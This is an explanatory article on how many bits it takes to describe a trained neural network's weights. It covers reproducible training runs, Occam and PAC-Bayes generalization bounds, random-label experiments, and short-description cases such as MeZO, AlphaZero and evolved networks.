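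The arithmetic comes from a library called RepOps. It adds numbers in the same order on all hardware and always rounds a × b + c twice, once after multiplying and once after adding. Because Apple's chips turn extremely small numbers into zero, RepOps does so everywhere. To compute an average, processors divide directly, while Nvidia's software multiplies by a reciprocal. The results can differ in the last digit, so RepOps always multiplies by the reciprocal. Its random number generator computes the i-th number directly from the seed and i, as JAX's does, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides up the work.

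The order of the data also had to be independent of the machines. In most training software, changing the number of GPUs changes which examples go into each batch. For Open-1B, random number generators started from the seed choose the source of the next document and shuffle the files and the documents within them. The program cuts the resulting single stream of tokens into pieces of equal length before distributing them to the GPUs. The GPUs add their gradients in a fixed pattern of pairs, which a single machine can follow one addition at a time.

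Skipped steps and interruptions would normally complicate the run's description. The program skipped ten steps after two batches produced unusually large gradients, but it followed a rule in the code, so the skips add no bits. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint and used the hashes to check the steps they had to repeat.

Those repeated steps are direct evidence that the replay works, but they cover only parts of the run. Donaghy and colleagues consider a full replay on one machine infeasible, so they want many auditors to check individual steps. At the speed they measured on one server with eight H100s, processing all 400 billion tokens would take about 110 days.

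Exactness slowed training. Ordinary PyTorch processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second on the full cluster and 6.8 times as many on a single server. Computing the hashes took another six seconds per step, about a fifth of the total time. To limit the slowdown, the team did most of the matrix arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which left the loss about 0.2 nats per token (0.3 bits) higher than in a comparison run with 16-bit numbers. The team could also train on only a tenth as much data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9.

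The seed was 42, which takes six bits in binary (101010). Donaghy and colleagues don't report the length of the code, so the table uses a generous estimate of 100,000 lines of 40 characters, including RepOps. For the data, the table uses the final model's loss on held-out text, which was 2.58 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Seed | 6 |
| Training code, assumed length | 32,000,000 |
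| Training data, 400 billion tokens | 1,500,000,000,000 |
| List of the weights at 16 bits | 26,000,000,000 |

Someone who already has the published dataset can therefore describe the weights in about 32 million bits, roughly 1/800 the length of the list.

### The cost in speed

Developers who only need repeatability on their own hardware can get it with less overhead than Gensyn did. DeepSeek built repeatability into the training of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so that its engineers could trace sudden jumps in the loss to their causes. Each processor on the GPU now has its own buffer instead of threads adding to a shared total, and a later step adds up the buffers in a fixed order. Where the engineers still use split-K, they store the partial sums separately and add them in a fixed order too. They also replaced cuBLAS with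 their own batch-invariant library.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of all this as minimal but gives no overall figure. The training software rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them between GPUs, which could prevent exact replay. Donaghy and colleagues point out that random rounding allows exact replay only if the random numbers come from a generator that gives the same numbers everywhere.

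Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, reports that the first batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, released in September 2025, gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34%. For matrix multiplication alone, Yang, Deng and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% against cuBLAS. They also made a GPU compiler add numbers in a balanced tree, and 19 of the 27 kernels they tested ran within 10% of their usual speed or better. The slowdown from fixing the order of additions on one type of hardware is thus becoming fairly small. Open-1B ran five times slower, but its results agreed across chips from different manufacturers.

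### The cost in bits

If nobody could replay Open-1B's training exactly, its description would need corrections like those for GPT-2, which had 21 corrections of 27 bits each for every 512 tokens, or about 1.1 bits per token. At that rate, the corrections for 400 billion tokens would take 440 billion bits, about 30% of the data term and 17 times the size of the list of weights.

This rough estimate may well be too low. A larger network computes more numbers per token, and each one could mismatch. The GPT-2 experiment also had 29 spare binary digits to absorb discrepancies before rounding, while a run that adds in 32 bits and rounds to BF16 has only 16. On the other hand, two runs on identical GPUs should disagree less often than runs on different types.

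The corrections hardly matter for K(w), because the data already makes the run description nearly 60 times longer than the list of weights, so the list is the better upper bound either way. Exact replay matters much more for the conditional bound. If the run can be replayed exactly, a receiver who has the data needs about 32 million bits. Otherwise, the corrections alone would be longer than the list, so the shortest available description would be the list itself, at 26 billion bits.

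## Why the conditional bound says little about simplicity

The conditional bound holds for every deterministic learner and every dataset, including learners that learn nothing useful. Someone who has the published dataset can rebuild Open-1B from a description about 800 times shorter than the list of its weights, but this doesn't show that training found something simple or that the model will do well on text it hasn't seen.

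### True labels and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. They replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same hyperparameters. The table shows runs of four networks without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to improve accuracy on new images. All four fitted the true labels perfectly.

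| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. If the training code states the number of steps, the larger number adds a few bits at most. If it instead stops training once the network fits the training set, the code is the same for both. The conditional bound on K(w|d) is therefore the same, to within a few bits, for the Inception network that recognizes 86% of new images and for the one trained on random labels, which does no better than the 10%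 expected from guessing.

The unconditional bound can differ between the two runs only through K(d). A random choice among ten labels takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 random labels take 166,096 bits. The raw pixels take 1.23 billion bits, about 7,400 times as many. The change is therefore small relative to the pixel data, and it comes from the labels rather than from the learning. Random labels may not even increase the bound, because a few thousand bits describe all 50,000 if they came from a seeded pseudorandom generator. The true labels, which people assigned by looking at pictures, may well need more.

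A network trained on random labels can still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the main directions of variation in the weights align with those in the images. This alignment explains why training on random labels first can help a network that later trains on real ones. The conditional bound would be the same if no such structure had formed.

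### The Occam bound

Description length does have a proven connection to performance on new examples, but only for a code that someone fixes before drawing the training sample. Let L(h) be the length of the message for a classifier h in such a code. Let R̂(h) be its error rate on n independent training examples and R(h) its error rate on new examples from the same source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

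R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the Occam bound, the simplest of a family known as PAC-Bayes bounds. The square root is a penalty for long descriptions, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The proof has three steps:

1. Take one classifier, chosen before the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its training error falls short of its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
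2. Allow the classifier h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)). Setting this equal to e^(−2nε²) and solving for ε gives the square root.
3. Add up the failure probabilities. The sum of 2^(−L) over all messages is at most 1, so the total is at most δ.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the same weighted sum to get a bound for language models.

The learner can look at the sample before picking h, because the guarantee covers every h at once. But the code must not depend on the sample. If the sample affects which classifier a message stands for, the examples are no longer an independent test of that classifier, so step 1 no longer applies.

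A lookup table can store the training set, return the stored label for any image in it, and answer "airplane" for every other image. For someone who already has the data, a short program describes this table completely, and 1,000 bits should be enough for it. The table makes no training errors, whether the labels are true or random, but it is right on only about 10% of new images. With L = 1,000, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a penalty of 0.083, so the error rate on new images should be at most 8.3%, but it is about 90%.

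The 1,000-bit message stands for a different table with each training set. Even if the images stay the same, there are 10^50,000 ways to label them, and all the resulting tables share one message. The sum in step 3 would have to include all of these tables.

The same problem arises for trained networks. If the sender and receiver agree on the training code before seeing any data, the code is part of the decoder and adds nothing to the message length. Given the data, the message is then only the 64-bit seed, and the penalty is 0.022. The bound would then imply that every network that fits the training set has a test error of at most 2.2%. The Inception network had a test error of 14% after training on true labels and 90% after training on random ones, so the invalid bound is wrong in both cases.

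The sender can make the code valid by including the data in the message. For the lookup table with random labels, the labels alone take 166,096 bits, which gives a penalty of 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no error rate, and including the images would increase the penalty further. With 50,000 examples, the penalty reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example, and a random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits. With only two classes, a random label takes one bit and the penalty is 0.59, which is still higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

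### Paying for a few examples

Unlike the lookup table, which depends on every training example, some classifiers depend on only a few, and the sender can point to those few in the sample. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with points in the plane, where a point is positive if it lies inside some unknown upright rectangle. The learner keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points and draws the smallest rectangle around them. This rectangle contains every positive point in the sample, and it contains no negative ones because it lies inside the unknown rectangle. Four examples are therefore enough to recover all the labels.

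Goldberg and colleagues give the proof that such a learner does well on new points. If four positions in the sample, say the 3rd, 17th, 20th and 41st, are chosen before the sample is drawn, the points in those positions determine a rectangle, and the other n − 4 points test it independently. If the rectangle's true error rate is above ε, the chance that it gets all the others right is at most e^(−ε(n−4)). The learner chooses the positions after seeing the sample, so the proof adds up this chance over all possible choices. With 1,000 points there are about 41 billion ways to choose four, so specifying one choice takes about 35 bits, and the error rate is at most 2.8% with 95% confidence.

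The four points can convey more than 35 bits of an ordinary code. A binary code of limited length covers only finitely many rectangles, as Cai and colleagues point out, while four points can pick out one from an infinite set. However, the points no longer count as test examples, so a lookup table, which keeps all n examples, has none left to test it.

Support vector machines and perceptrons, two older kinds of classifier, depend on only part of their training data once training ends. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) adds decision trees to the list. Ordinary deep networks use every example, but an algorithm called Pick-to-Learn makes them use fewer. Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, describe how it works:

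1. Compute the network's loss on every training example.
2. Add the example with the highest loss to the kept set.
3. Update the network on the kept set, and compute the losses again.
4. Stop when the loss on every other example is below a chosen threshold.

A receiver needs only the seed, the code and the kept examples to repeat this run. At each step, the algorithm adds the example with the highest loss in the whole training set to the kept set. That example also has the highest loss among the kept examples the receiver hasn't yet used, so the receiver's copy of the algorithm picks the same examples in the same order.

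Comeau and colleagues stress that the error rate in the bound must be measured on the examples outside the kept set. If the network gets all of those right, the bound is about 5.7% when 500 of 50,000 examples are kept, about 36% when 5,000 are kept, and above 100% when half are kept.

A general theorem also limits how many examples a learner needs to keep. The limit depends on the VC dimension d of a set of two-way classifiers, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Cai and colleagues proved in November 2026 that about d² examples are always enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and a short extra message. The best earlier bound that didn't depend on the sample size was exponential in d. AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the new proof.

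The theorem doesn't help with large networks. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that can give n points any labels, using 2n weights plus one for each coordinate of a point. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 color values, that is 103,072 weights. Networks of this form have a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so d² is at least 2.5 billion, far more than the number of images.

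### Setting part of the data aside

The receiver can also have some of the training data without adding to the message length, if the bound uses only the rest to measure error. If the training set is split into two parts, A and B, the code may depend on A in any way. For instance, it could assign short messages to weights close to those of a network trained on A. The error rate R̂ and the number of examples n in the Occam bound then come from B alone, and the proof still holds because the code doesn't depend on B. Such a code corresponds to a data-dependent prior.

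*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reports bounds with and without this help. With it, the bound on the error rate fell from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless think that the weaker bounds are more informative. When they used a data-dependent prior, the description of the final network, given the one trained on A, often shrank to almost nothing. Nearly all the learning had taken place on A, and the bound does not count that learning. They found that training a network on A and measuring its error on B gives about as good a bound.

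That procedure uses the conditional bound correctly. Suppose someone trains on 40,000 images, with the seed and code fixed in advance, and holds back the other 10,000. Given the 40,000 images, the weights take no bits to describe. The bound adds a penalty of √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, to the error rate measured on the held-back images. If all the labels were random, the measured error would be about 90% and the guarantee about 91%. The short description is legitimate here, but everything the bound establishes about the network comes from the held-back images.

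Unlabeled images can also be excluded from the description length. Yang and colleagues use a theorem by Blum and Langford in which the training and test examples are drawn together and then split at random. The code may depend on all the images but not on the split. Because the trained weights depend on the split, Yang and colleagues include it in the message. Specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

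### The weights and the function they compute

How well a network does on new examples depends only on the function it computes, and many different weight files give the same function. Renumbering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function (apart from rounding). A layer of 512 units has 512! orders, and specifying one takes about 3,875 bits. The network in the table above has three such layers, so specifying their orders takes about 11,600 bits.

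This saving is a small part of the 55 million bits needed to list that network's weights. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* concludes that permutations can't explain why networks with far more weights than data still do well on new examples. The number of weights grows with the square of a layer's width, while the saving grows only slightly faster than the width.

Other differences between the file and the function can be larger. If all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. A thousand such incoming weights, each filled with 32 random bits from electrical noise, add about 32,000 bits to K(w) without changing the function. In general, if f is the function and the architecture is part of the decoder, K(f) ≤ K(w) + O(1), because the weights are one way to describe f. An upper bound on K(w) is therefore also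 an upper bound on K(f), up to a constant, but it may be very loose because no inequality holds in the other direction.

The number of weights is no better as a measure of how simple the function is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, mention the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. With enough digits in α, the sign of the curve can match any labels at any number of suitably chosen points, because the digits encode the labels.

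*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* gets around the exact string by considering all the weights that fit the training set. Let p be the fraction of random networks that fit it, so that a network found by guessing takes about log₂(1/p) bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate of all the networks that fit is at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

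If one random network in 2^1,000 fits 10,000 two-way labels, the bound is 7.1% at 95% confidence. The proof is valid because the distribution of random networks doesn't depend on the data. For random labels the bound is useless, as it should be. The fractions for all 2ⁿ possible labelings add up to 1, so for most labelings p can't be much larger than 2⁻ⁿ, which makes the bound about 69% or worse.

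The result is about the average network that fits the training data. It applies to a trained network only if training produces a fairly typical member of that group, which the theorem doesn't prove.

### Training code as an explanation

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argue that the rules of learning describe a network compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their connections or the responses of individual units. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, and suggest that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

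The training code can explain some of what a network does. It shows, for instance, that the network applies the same filter at every position in an image, which helps explain why it can recognize a frog in any corner. But most of the run description is data. In the earlier example of a model with a billion weights, the seed and code made up 0.0004% of the description. In the random-label experiments, the same code produced both the Inception network that recognizes frogs and the one that doesn't, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

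One could extend the account to "this code, run on these photographs". The phrase is short, but the complete description has to include the photographs themselves, which makes it long. Someone who wants to use it to find out how the network will classify a new picture still has to carry out the whole training run. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that philosophers distinguish between not knowing what a model has learned and not knowing how it came to learn it. The training code mainly helps explain how the model came to learn what it did.

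A short description isn't necessarily a good explanation, even when the data term is tiny. A chess player could read AlphaZero's whole description, which consists of the rules of chess and the learning algorithm, and still not know why it gave up a bishop on move 20. The explanation lies in the results of an enormous computation, and K doesn't include computing time.

### Evidence for a simplicity bias

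Many networks fit the same training set perfectly but disagree about new examples. Training has a simplicity bias if it tends to pick the ones with short descriptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that neural networks have such a bias, on the grounds that networks trained on real data are highly compressible.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single model depends on the choice of code, and they know of no theorem that connects simplicity to performance on new examples. The Occam bound doesn't provide that connection, because its L is only the length of a message in some code fixed in advance. For example, two people could agree on a list of 1,024 lookup tables, each covering every possible image and filled with random labels. Any table on the list takes ten bits to name, and the penalty for 50,000 examples is one percentage point,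 though hardly any classifier could be more complex. The guarantee still holds, because a table that is wrong on 90% of new images will also be wrong on about 90% of the training images. The bound on the error itself is low only if some classifier with a short message also fits the training data. Whether such a classifier exists depends on the problem as well as on the code.

Evidence for a simplicity bias therefore has to use a code that doesn't depend on the labels. The code can still depend on the images, so the relevant quantity is K(w|images). A network that fits every label reproduces the labels when run on the images, so for truly random labels K(w|images) must be at least about 166,096 bits. True labels impose no such minimum, so a network that fits them could have a much shorter description, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

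Lotfi and colleagues ran one with a convolutional network and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 weights. They computed all the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix and v is a much shorter list of numbers. Only v changes in training. A seed can supply θ₀ and P, so the message consists mainly of a rounded and compressed version of v.

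On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the convolutional network compressed better than the fully connected one and had a better bound. When Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the images, the convolutional network lost this advantage. With shuffled labels, short lists v couldn't fit the training set, and lists long enough to fit the training set took more bits than the training data. The bound was 100% for both networks at every length of v.

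These differences are evidence, because the code stayed the same and only the data or the architecture changed. In 2026 Qiu and colleagues obtained useful bounds of this kind even for language models with a billion weights. But the results mainly show that real data, unlike data with shuffled labels, allow short descriptions. A learner with no preference for simplicity might give the same results if most networks that fit real data were compressible. Restricting training to v also limits the networks it can reach, so some of the simplicity comes from the experimenters' choice.

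Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of small batches leads training to simple networks. They compared ordinary training with training that used the whole training set for each update. The best bounds were 11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 74.68% and 75.3% for one network on CIFAR-10. If training is biased toward simple networks, the bias doesn't seem to depend on the random batches.

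Yang and colleagues measured description length during training instead. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed what they call the prequential regret. They split the training data into 40 blocks and added up the bits needed to encode each block's labels with a model trained on the earlier blocks. They then subtracted the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final model. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test error and training error. For an estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation was only 0.08.

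A high correlation isn't very surprising, though. Each model encodes labels it hasn't been trained on, so the regret is a sum of losses on held-out examples minus the training loss. The gap between test and training error has much the same form. Yang and colleagues do prove a link from regret to description length, but the proof assumes that the final weights don't nearly determine the training labels, which can fail when a network memorizes strongly. Their guarantee on test error also multiplies the average regret by 40 at 95% confidence, so it is far weaker than the correlation might suggest.

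A direct test would compare networks that fit the same data equally well. One way to get a comparison network is to train on the 50,000 correctly labeled images plus thousands of extra images with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fit their training labels perfectly at every level of label corruption, so this network should fit all the true labels and still do badly on new images. Both networks need the same architecture, and the experimenters would have to choose the code before training either one.

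If the ordinary network had a much shorter message than many such rivals, training produced a simpler solution even though more complicated ones were available. Rivals found by other methods, such as random search on small problems, would help show whether this bias toward simplicity comes from gradient descent or from the architecture. If networks found by random search typically had equally short messages, gradient descent would explain little of the bias.

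## Training runs that do have a short description

For most language models, the training data takes many more bits than the weights, so the unconditional bound is no better than a plain list of the weights. Some runs have a shorter description because they use very little data, data that a short program can generate, or an algorithm that lets the data affect the weights only through a few recorded choices.

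### Fine-tuning on a megabyte of text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Write w₀ for the old weights and w₁ for the new ones. For a receiver who has w₀,

K(w₁|w₀) ≤ K(s) + K(d|w₀) + K(c) + O(1),

where d is only the fine-tuning data. The data term is conditional on w₀ because the receiver can use the old model as the predictor in a text compressor.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight language model, for 625 steps on 1,000 examples of each task. If each example has 1,000 characters, the dataset is one megabyte, or 8 million bits. At four characters per token and 4 bits per token, it compresses to 1 million bits. Adding the earlier estimate of 320,000 bits for training code gives a description of about 1.3 million bits. Listing the new weights at 16 bits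 each takes 208 billion bits, about 160,000 times as many.

Developers often avoid storing a full copy of the weights by using LoRA, which leaves the old weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. Malladi and colleagues put the LoRA file for the 66-billion-weight version of OPT at 38 megabytes, which is still over 200 times longer than 1.3 million bits. This gap illustrates a warning from Finzi and colleagues that storing the weights directly can greatly overestimate the information in a large model trained on little data.

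The bound also limits how much information fine-tuning can add. Suppose the new model can recite a manual that no program could compress below 10 million bits. Fine-tuning added at most 1.3 million bits, so the old weights must already have contained at least 8.7 million bits of information about the manual.

With even less data, the code becomes the largest part of the description. Malladi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, on 16 examples per class. For a task with two classes, that is 32 sentences, or perhaps 3,200 characters. They compress to about 3,200 bits, about 1% of the code's size.

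Reinforcement learning can use few bits of data even when the model trains on a lot of text. If the model trains on its own answers and the run can be replayed exactly, the seed and the current weights determine those answers, so the data term covers only the questions and the program that grades the answers. If people grade the answers, their ratings count as data too.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero doesn't even need questions. Its self-play starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

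1. From the current position, a search program uses the network to look several moves ahead, and it works out a probability for each move.
2. The program samples a move from these probabilities and continues until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network, without any search, comes closer to the search program's output.
4. The next games use the new weights.

The network plays better with search than without it, so it can learn from the games it plays with search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) calls this amplification. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes this training loop as fitting a network to the output of a slower program that contains the network.

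The description of AlphaZero's training run consists of a seed, the training code, the search program, the rules of the game and the number of steps. A million bits should be plenty for the programs and rules. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the run lasted 700,000 steps, a number that takes about 28 bits to write. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion among chess programs, after 300,000 steps, a number that takes 27 bits. The network was random at step 0, so the descriptions of the random network and the one that overtook Stockfish differ by fewer than 30 bits.

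DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm. The descriptions of these training runs differ mainly in the rules of the game, although a network trained for chess is useless for playing Go.

Self-play always uses the latest weights, so if many machines play at once, each machine's games depend on when it receives updates. For exact replay, the code has to fix those times, or the sender has to record them.

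### Modular arithmetic and grokking

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A one-line program can print the full table of 12,769 sums of two numbers from 0 to 112. Researchers use such tables to study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. For addition and multiplication, they used 20% of the possible equations, or 2,554 for each operation. Someone who didn't recognize the pattern would need 17,400 bits to write down the answers and about 9,200 more to identify the equations. With the formula for the answers and a seeded random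 choice of equations, both take almost no bits to describe.

Listing the network's roughly 200,000 weights takes over 6 million bits, but a program as short as Karpathy's *microgpt*, about 80,000 bits, could probably do the training. Every checkpoint could then be described in about 80,000 bits plus the step number, which takes 17 bits at step 1,000 and 25 bits at step 100,000. This upper bound is almost the same whether the network has memorized its equations or learned to add.

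DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity with lossy compression instead, and got a very different curve. For each checkpoint, their procedure worked as follows:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler one that can be stored as smaller matrices, if this saves space.
2. Round all the numbers to multiples of some step size.
3. Reject the result if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance, usually 1.
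4. Compress the simplified weights with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the size.

A search over the settings in the first two steps then found the smallest acceptable file. In networks trained with regularization, which favors simpler weights, this file grew while the network memorized the training data and shrank as it began to generalize. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their files stayed large.

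The curve depends on how good the compressor is. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the original weights, the compressed size hardly changed during training, because random detail left over from the initial weights took up most of the file. Rounding without the simpler matrices gave files about twice as large as the full method. With rounding alone, the rise and fall also did not appear for addition and subtraction in networks regularized only by weight decay, which keeps weights small.

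Both results can be true because the compressed file gives only an upper bound on K, which can rise and fall while K stays about the same. The simplified weights also have a short run description, since a short deterministic program can do the simplifying. Bzip2 can't find that description because it can't retrain the network. The size of its output measures how much detail the network needs to keep its loss, using the same code throughout training. The rise and fall is evidence that the network changed, but not that K did. Even the smallest files were too large to give a useful bound on test error.

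### Seed and draw

In some runs, the training data may be large but affect the weights only through a few choices based on it. The simplest case is a network found by guessing random weights, which the receiver can rebuild from a seed and the number of the successful draw.

If each draw fits the training data with probability P, the chance that the first 7/P draws all fail is at most e⁻⁷, or less than 0.1%. So more than 99.9% of the time, the number of the first successful draw takes at most about log₂(1/P) + 3 bits to write down. Bernstein and Yue use a cruder inequality in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* and allow 10 extra bits instead of 3.

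They also work out two extreme cases for infinitely wide networks with random weights and two-way labels. If a network's outputs for different images are unrelated, it gets each label right with probability 1/2. A random network then fits 10,000 labels with probability 2^(−10,000), and the draw number takes about 10,000 bits, as many as the labels. If the architecture always gives images of one class the same output and images of the other class the opposite output, half of all random networks label every image correctly. The draw number then takes about one bit, however many images there are.

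Nobody can find a language model by drawing random weights, but good draws are much more common near the weights of a trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add random noise to those weights:

θ′ = θ + σε(s),

where s is a seed, ε(s) the noise it generates and σ the size of the change. They try up to 5,000 seeds, keep the models that score best on some examples, and let those models vote on new questions. For a receiver who has θ and the numbered list of seeds and noise sizes, picking one of 5,000 models takes 12.3 bits. Picking 50 takes about 400.

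Those 400 bits can have a large effect. With 5,000 draws and 50 voters, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 56.6% to 69.0% on a set of questions about photographs. Such gains may be partly superficial, since on a set of school mathematics problems, more of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format than from correcting wrong ones. A single draw did much worse than 50, and the method failed for very small models and for models without prior training.

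Later work found limits even for trained models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 draws at several noise sizes, then tested each model's 20 best draws on new examples. In 12 of 18 models, at least one draw still improved the mathematics score, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. For the three behaviors that required the most precise changes to the weights, no draw helped in any model. Choosing one of 300 draws takes only 8.2 bits, which evidently wasn't enough for those behaviors.

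### Networks stored as mutation seeds

A genetic algorithm makes choices like these repeatedly. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved networks with over 4 million weights to play Atari video games. In each generation, the algorithm made 1,000 new networks by adding random noise to the weights of the best 20 from the previous generation, then scored them by having them play. Overall, the evolved networks played about as well as those trained with the gradient-based methods of the time.

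The noise comes from a generator, so a network's ancestry is enough to rebuild it. The receiver starts with the seed of the first network and adds the noise from each later seed in turn. For the racing game Enduro, a run lasted 348 generations. At 28 bits per seed, 349 seeds take at most

349 × 28 = 9,772 bits,

or about 1.2 kilobytes. Listing 4 million weights at 32 bits takes 128 million bits. The list of seeds can be even shorter than this, because the best network also passes into the next generation unchanged, which adds no seed. Such and colleagues report that the final Atari networks compressed 8,000- to 50,000-fold, which works out at roughly 90 to 570 seeds each.

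The seeds could also be shorter, because they only have to distinguish the new networks of one generation. For 1,000 networks, 10 bits are enough, and the Enduro player then takes 3,490 bits. Each generation adds at most 10 bits, no matter how many hours of play went into the scores, and the receiver doesn't need a copy of the game.

The receiver needs the source of the noise. Such and colleagues used a large precomputed table of random numbers, in which a 28-bit seed marks one of 268 million positions. If a pseudorandom generator filled the table, a short program can regenerate it. Otherwise the receiver needs the table itself, which would take up far more space than the network.

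This code can't compress a network trained in another way, but it is still useful for sending evolved networks between machines. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) keeps a copy of every parent on each machine, so a message only has to contain the parent's number and one new seed.

### MeZO

Picking the best draw discards most of the information in the scores. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) contrasts this with evolution strategies, which combine the scores of all the draws into one update. MeZO, the fine-tuning method that Malladi and colleagues developed to save memory, needs only one random direction per update:

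1. Generate a random direction z from the step's seed, with one number for each weight.
2. Compute the loss on a batch of examples at θ + εz and at θ − εz, where ε is a small number.
3. Divide the difference between the losses by 2ε. The result, g, is the slope of the loss in the direction z.
4. Change the weights to θ − ηgz, where η is the step size.

The examples in the batch affect the weights only through g. One seed generates the seeds for all the steps, so a receiver who has the old weights needs only that seed and the value of g at each step. For a model with 66 billion weights trained for 20,000 steps, storing g at 16 bits per step takes 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A list of the weights at 16 bits each would be about 3.3 million times as long.

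On 7 of the 11 tasks tested with OPT-13B, MeZO and its variants beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it. They needed many more steps, but each step was faster.

The receiver doesn't need the training data or any further runs of the network. This also avoids most of the difficulty of exact replay, because the receiver updates each weight separately, without long sums whose order could vary. The receiver must still match the sender's random numbers and rounding, and the sender must use the rounded 16-bit value of g during training.

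Storing the training examples sometimes takes fewer bits than storing g. It doesn't in the earlier example, where the megabyte of text compresses to about 1 million bits, more than the 20,000 slopes take. But if the 1,000 examples had only 100 characters each, they would compress to 100,000 bits, and the receiver could compute the slopes from them, provided that the losses came out exactly the same. This would save bits but require running the 66-billion-weight network 40,000 times.

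### The work of rebuilding

The table lists the work of rebuilding the weights alongside the bit counts. The bit counts in the first and last rows apply when the receiver already has the old weights, and those in the last two rows exclude the short program that adds up the noise.

| Network | Description, in bits | List of weights, in bits | Work for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, fine-tuned on 1 MB | 1.3 million | 208 billion | 625 training steps |
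| AlphaZero for chess | about 1 million | many millions | 700,000 training steps and all the games |
| Addition modulo 113, step 100,000 | about 80,000 | over 6 million | 100,000 small training steps |
| Evolved Enduro player | at most 9,772 | 128 million | up to 348 additions of noise |
| OPT-66B, fine-tuned with MeZO | 320,000 | 1.06 trillion | 20,000 additions of noise |

K does not count the computation shown in the last column. Turning AlphaZero's description into weights takes thousands of hours on specialized chips, while a receiver who has the list of weights can start playing at once.

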